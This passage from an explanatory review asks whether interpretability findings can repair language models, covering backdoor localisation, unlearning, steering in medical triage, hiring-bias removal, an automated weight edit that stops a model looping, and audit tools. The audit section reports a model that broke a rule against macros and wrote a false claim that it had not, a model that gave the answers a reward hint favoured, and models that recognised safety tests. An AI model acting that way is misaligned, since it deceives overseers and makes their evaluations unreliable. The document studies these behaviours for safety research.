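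The researchers also trained models in which the backdoor examples could update only certain latents, so they knew where to expect the circuit. The circuits they found lay largely within those latents. Here the diagnosis did locate the part to change, because the training method had made the backdoor separable and kept the base model's weights frozen.

The method works only if the developer uses it for the fine-tuning, so it can't help with an ordinary model from someone else. The search also needs examples of the trigger, which a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would not have. The fixed hostile phrase is a simpler target than a backdoor that changes how a model reasons.

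Anthropic applied a similar idea to dangerous knowledge with a method called GRAM. During training, GRAM routes knowledge of each sensitive subject into its own module, which the developer can later delete. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module removed the model's ability in that subject about as effectively as never training on it, without harming general performance. Restoring the deleted knowledge was also about as hard as teaching it to a model never trained on it, whereas a small amount of fine-tuning could undo a conventional unlearning method.

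### When a bypass is good enough

Removal is not always worthwhile, since it can damage unrelated knowledge that depends on the same neurons, such as the neuron that supports "John". If a company wants its chatbot to stop swearing at customers, a bypass that works in nearly all conversations may be enough, even if the toxic neurons remain, because the company controls the weights and an occasional failure does limited harm.

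Suppressing a behavior only on tested inputs is harder to justify, because ordinary users can enter other inputs without trying to get around the correction. If an edited model goes back to an old fact whenever a user mentions that fact, then for practical purposes it has not been updated.

A bypass is least adequate when the remaining knowledge is dangerous and other people can modify the model. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), once developers publish a model's weights, it often takes little computing power to undo protections added after training. Filtering the original training data usually takes much more computing power to reverse, but the institute found that it may not withstand fine-tuning, which can teach the model the omitted material.

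After a correction meant to remove knowledge from a model, developers could compare how much training it takes to restore that knowledge with how much it takes to teach it to a similar model that never had it. If restoring it takes 1% as much training, most of the knowledge is probably still there, regardless of the model's score on the usual test. If the two amounts are about equal, the correction has achieved as much as leaving the material out of training would have, and any further protection has to come from controlling who can use or retrain the model.

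## Attempts to repair errors in working systems

Unlike a researcher who has planted a fault, a developer who finds an error in a working system usually doesn't know which training examples caused it and may not have a copy of the model without it. The developer can still look for a direction or feature associated with the error and try to use it to correct the error.

### Missed hazards in patient messages

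Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this on medical triage, the task of picking out patients who need urgent help. They used 400 messages, which physicians labeled as hazardous or harmless. A physician wrote 200 of them for the study, and 132 of these described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The other 200 came from real patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, and only 12 described a hazard.

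Two models assessed each message in free text, and a program searched their answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" to decide whether the model had caught the hazard. By this measure, Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, which passes information through 33,732 labeled medical concepts that a user can turn up or down, caught 51 (35%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.982.

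Basu and colleagues tested four methods of turning internal information into better answers:

- In Steerling-8B, they set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to chosen values.
- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and fixed the 20 features most associated with hazards at their average level in the hazards Qwen had caught.
- They used the logit lens to choose layer 22 of Qwen, then added the difference between its average activations on caught and missed hazards.
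- They used probes to choose layer 23 and added the same kind of difference there.

The study calls its third method activation patching, but it is steering in the sense used here. It differs from the fourth mainly in the layer used, so the study is closer to a comparison of three methods than of four. The table shows the best result for each method and the random controls. For the concepts, it also includes the setting that the random control copied.

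| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts at their 95th percentile in caught hazards, Steerling-8B | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts turned off, Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts turned off, Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard SAE features, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Random SAE features, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
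| Difference of averages, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Difference of averages, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, layer 23, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The best vector raised the number of hazards Qwen caught from 65 to 80, or 56% of all hazards. At a strength of 1, it corrected five misses but lost five correct detections, no better than a random direction, which corrected seven and lost seven.

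Turning the hazard concepts off corrected almost as many misses as setting them to the 95th percentile of their activations in hazards the model caught, which is hard to explain if the model uses those concepts to flag hazards. Changing random concepts worked about as well, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. Almost all the concepts already had activations near zero, so they seem to contribute little to the model's answers.

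### How much Qwen knew

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what Qwen encodes and what it does, calculated by subtracting 45.1% from 98.2%, but these numbers measure different things. The 98.2% is an AUC, which reflects only how well the probe ranks the messages. The 45.1% is sensitivity, the share of hazards caught, which depends on how readily the model flags a message. A probe with an AUC of 0.98 would catch no hazards if its threshold were too high.

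It is fairer to compare the two on accuracy. The probe classified 96% of the messages correctly, while Qwen answered correctly on 65 hazards and 216 harmless messages, or 70% of the total, a gap of 26 points.

The search for phrases also missed many good answers. The prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the message, so Qwen often gave advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the list of phrases. A better search raised Qwen's measured sensitivity to 73% and reduced the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39, so about half of the errors that the steering was supposed to correct were not errors.

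This also weakens the steering results. If Qwen caught half of the "missed" hazards but described them in other words, the difference between caught and missed hazards is partly a difference in wording. Some of the 19 corrections may then be rewordings too. Basu and colleagues argue that the search doesn't bias the comparison because it treats steered and unsteered answers alike, but it would if steering changed which phrases Qwen used.

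The probe's accuracy may also come partly from how the dataset was built. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A classifier that labeled every physician-written message hazardous and every other message harmless would be right on 320 of the 400 messages, or 80%, which is higher than Qwen's measured accuracy.

The probe did better than this, so it must also use other information. But its AUC was 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing. Much of the signal must be in the words themselves, so the result is only weak evidence that Qwen inferred that a patient was in danger and then failed to act on it. Separate results for physicians' and patients' messages would help settle the question.

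### What the steering tests leave open

Basu and colleagues trained their small sparse autoencoder on 62,662 activations from the same 400 messages, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. The autoencoder was barely sparse, with 1,455 features active on a typical token to represent an activation of only 3,584 numbers. The researchers mention that an autoencoder trained on more text might isolate hazards better.

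Steering with these features changed nothing, which is also strange. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but McGrath and colleagues found that compensation restored only about 70% of what an ablation removed. Even a weak push along a random direction changed the result for 14 of the 144 hazards. The feature steering may have been far too weak, or a coding error may have kept it from reaching the model. Raising the strength until Qwen's text broke down would have shown whether the intervention worked at all.

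The strongest vector has no random control because the researchers ran out of computing time. At half that strength, the random direction lost more detections than it gained, so the choice of direction probably mattered. More seriously, the comparison covers only the 144 hazards. A vector that made Qwen recommend urgent care to everyone would correct every miss and lose no correct detection. Ruling this out requires counting false alarms on the 256 harmless messages under steering. The vector also came from the 144 cases it was tested on, so it may perform worse on new ones.

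Basu and colleagues steered with a vector that contrasts caught hazards with missed ones. This vector has a cosine of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazardous from harmless messages. They therefore did not directly test whether the near-perfect detector's direction could be used to control the model.

The study shows that several simple forms of steering left most of the measured misses uncorrected in two models. The claim in its subtitle, that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors", is broader than that result. Basu and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weight editing, and they propose training guided by the probes as a next step.

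### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025) had more success with language models that screen job applicants. Realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, brought out racial and gender biases of up to 12% in interview rates. Instructions to be fair did not reliably remove them. Karvonen and Marks then found directions in the activations that represent race and gender, and set the activations to a neutral value along each:

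h → h + (c − v·h)·v

Here v is a direction of length 1 and c is the neutral value. If two applications have values of 3 and −1 along v, and c is 1, the edit sets both to 1. The remaining bias was below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%, and the models kept most of their general performance.

In this case, finding the direction that carried the information, v, also identified what to neutralize. If two applications differ only along v and the edit covers every token, later layers receive the same input for both, so the model's decision must be the same. Real applications also differ in other directions, which could explain the remaining bias.

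The desired change was also easier to specify than in triage. A fair screening model has to ignore certain information, so the developer only needs to know what to remove. A triage model has to use information about danger to write a different answer, and a probe doesn't show how to make it do that.

### Stopping a small model from repeating itself

In November 2026, an AI system carried out both the diagnosis and the repair. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, often repeats the same few lines of reasoning until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it reached the 32,768-token limit 93% of the time. Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's mathematics without gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, which raised accuracy from 7.9% to 48.1% and cut the share of answers that reached the limit to 33%.

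Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, went through Astra's logs and reconstructed the steps:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. The difference between the model's average activations on the two versions, scaled to length 1, gave a loop direction u.
2. It edited the output matrix W of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. From each chosen column w it subtracted a multiple of the part that points along u: w → w − α·(u·w)·u.
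3. It tried different columns and values of α on practice problems. The final edit used α = 6 on the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to u on looping text.

A column that contributed 2 along u contributes 0 after an edit with α = 1. With α = 6, it contributes 2 − 12 = −10, so it pushes the model away from looping.

If the edit covers every column, the layer's output changes from W·h to

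W·h − α·(u·W·h)·u

The strength of the push depends on how far the layer would have moved the model toward looping, so the same direction can be used both to detect the layer's contribution to the fault and to correct it.

The improvement depended on the direction of the edit. When Astra edited every column with α = 1, accuracy on the practice problems rose from about 9% to 33%. It rose to 55% with the final choice of columns. The same kind of edit along a random direction reached only 12.5%.

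However, people supplied some of the diagnosis. According to Wang and colleagues at UC San Diego, the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem, but not how to fix it. The model's developers had also warned of it. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that Takehi and colleagues' summary suggests Astra repaired Qwen by reading its raw weights, when Astra wrote Python programs to do so. That matters for claims about Astra's abilities, but it makes the repair a more useful example here, because a human researcher could follow the same procedure.

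### Other ways to repair the same fault

Wang and colleagues showed that Astra's edit is input-dependent steering, and they improved on the edit. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own output did. The difference was smaller in Barry's tests, where Astra's direction reached 51.7% on MATH-500 and a direction from Qwen's own output reached 47.8%.

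Barry replaced Astra's search for columns, which had taken about eight hours, with a calculation that takes minutes. Let v hold the amount of u to add to each column. The push at a token with neuron activations h is then (v·h)·u, and the calculation looks for the smallest v, measured by Σ|v_j|, for which

v·h ≤ −δ on looping tokens

|v·h| ≤ ε on productive tokens

The constant δ sets how hard to push looping text away from u, and ε limits the effect on productive text. No v meets all these conditions exactly, so the calculation penalizes violations. The resulting edit changed only eight columns per layer, an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit, and matched its score on MATH-500 (51.7% against 50.9%). The diagnosis supplied a direction, and the examples of looping and productive text determined when to apply it.

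A repair in a different part of the network also worked. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned only the weights with the largest gradients, using the model's own correct answers to practice problems. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%, depending on how many weights Syed trained. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights raised it to only 16.3%.

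The gradients pointed mostly to one channel in each of the first three layers, and the value of each of these channels hardly varies between inputs. If a channel's value is always close to 5, raising a weight that reads it by 0.1 adds about 0.5 on every input. The edit therefore works like a constant steering vector. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit limited to those channels.

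Astra's edit did better at the full limit of 32,768 tokens (52.1% against about 45.7%), while Syed's did far better at 4,096 (39.5% against 6.7%). Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's reached 62.2% at the full limit and used half as many tokens. So the success of Astra's edit doesn't show that the looping is located in layers 15 and 19. Random weights and random directions gave poor results, though, so not every edit works.

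The looping occurs in the model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. The developers ship the model with this mode off, and Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% with that setting. For mathematics alone, a user could have had most of the edit's benefit more simply by keeping the default setting.

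The same comparison suggests that the edit let the model use an ability it already had. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, accuracy rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Qwen also improved outside mathematics. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 21% to 62%, as would be expected if looping had been spoiling answers of every kind.

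### How Anthropic used internal findings in audits

AI companies also study the internals of their own models before release. During its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two modified copies of the model. The first, V, turns an activation h into a written description. The second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes

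‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so V learns to write down what R needs. The descriptions contain many false details, such as sentences that never appeared in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely on themes that recur across several tokens, and check them by other means.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language, and the tool helped trace this fault to its cause. Its descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the answer began, as if the model had decided that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples. The case study ends with that discovery, but the clear correction is to repair or remove the examples and train again. The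 diagnosis was useful even though it did not identify a part of the network to edit.

Another finding explained a behavior without leading to a correction. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and later relied on that answer. A separate analysis with SAE features supported this. This evidence makes deliberate deception a less likely explanation, but a developer would still have to find a way to make the model report such conflicts.

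The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, included a case in which the model was told not to use macros in a task, used one anyway, and added a line to its program claiming that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned. Anthropic could use this to recognize the problem in training, but the finding doesn't show how to remove it.

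In a toy version of the problem, a description did supply a correction. Opus 4.6 receives a request for an odd number, along with a hint that even numbers earn a reward, and it almost always gives an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and used R to turn both versions back into activations. They then steered with the difference:

v = R(edited description) − R(original description)

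This intervention made the model give odd numbers more often than a random vector did, and its answers remained numbers. The same technique changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were strange. The paper presents these experiments as evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, not as a competitive way to steer it.

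Anthropic also used the tool for monitoring. A safety test can give misleading results if the model recognizes it as a test, so the researchers looked for signs of this recognition in the tool's descriptions from 50 random tokens of each answer. The signs appeared in more than 5% of answers on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%. The researchers rewrote the questions in 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, which lowered the rate or left it unchanged in every case. They used the finding to correct the tests rather than the model, much as the toxic persona feature was more useful as a warning than as a means of repair.

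### Alerting people instead of steering the model

Basu and colleagues similarly suggest that a hospital could use their probe to flag messages where Qwen may have missed a hazard, rather than to steer the model toward the right answer. A person would then review the flagged messages.

The value of the alerts depends on how common hazards are. Among the real patients' messages, 6% contained one. If a detector caught 90% of hazards and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless messages, then in 1,000 messages with 60 hazards it would flag 54 hazards and 47 harmless messages, so slightly more than half of the alerts would be correct. If only six of the 1,000 messages contained a hazard, it would flag about five hazards and 50 harmless messages, and staff might begin to ignore the alerts.

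A hospital would need to test the probe on its own messages, since the probe may have learned to recognize text written by physicians. It should also compare the probe with an ordinary classifier that reads the message directly. The probe's AUC of 0.96 at the earliest layer suggests that such a classifier could do nearly as well.

Even an accurate alert helps only if people make better decisions with it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that giving people explanations doesn't reliably improve their performance, and recommends testing this with the people who will use the system. Basu and colleagues want regulators to ask for evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors, instead of assuming this.

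An alert also does not fix the fault. That may be acceptable in triage, where a nurse can answer a flagged message, but an alert is less useful for the looping model, because the user would get a warning instead of an answer.

### How to judge interpretability research

These cases bear on a wider disagreement about what interpretability is for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues argue that researchers should focus on solving specific problems instead of only trying to reverse-engineer models. They recommend measuring progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and give quick feedback.

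Orgad and colleagues made a related argument in May 2026. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights lead to decisions outside the field that people would not otherwise have made. They want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and fine-tuning as well as with other interpretability methods, and to check that an intervention works in new settings without harming other abilities. They concede that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that interpretability does better than the alternatives.

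By this standard, the hiring correction is a strong example because instructions had not reliably removed the bias. The language-switching diagnosis is promising because it led the researchers to look for a particular defect in the training data. Astra's edit is less impressive as a practical repair, since the default setting gave a similar score in mathematics. It is still good evidence that a diagnosis can identify a direction that works for controlling the model.

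In the essay *In Defense of Curiosity* (December 2025), Bau defended research without an immediate use, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't ask every project to produce an application. One of their examples supports Bau's argument. Research on how attention heads continue repeated patterns later influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Anyone who judged that research by whether it repaired a model would have missed its value.

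Curiosity is a convincing reason to fund and publish diagnoses, but it is no reason to claim that a particular diagnosis will lead to a repair. An explanation of how a model misreads a tool's result is worth knowing, and can be correct, even if no edit follows from it. If a researcher offers that explanation as a way to fix the model, it has to meet the standard for corrections.

Orgad and colleagues list fact editing by Meng and colleagues as work with both a concrete action and strong validation. The edits pass many tests, but Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact barely predicted where editing it would succeed. An action can therefore pass its tests even if part of the insight behind it was unnecessary, so their standard should test the insight as well as the action. Researchers can do this by repeating the correction without the insight, using a random direction, an untraced layer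 or ordinary fine-tuning, and measuring how much worse it performs.
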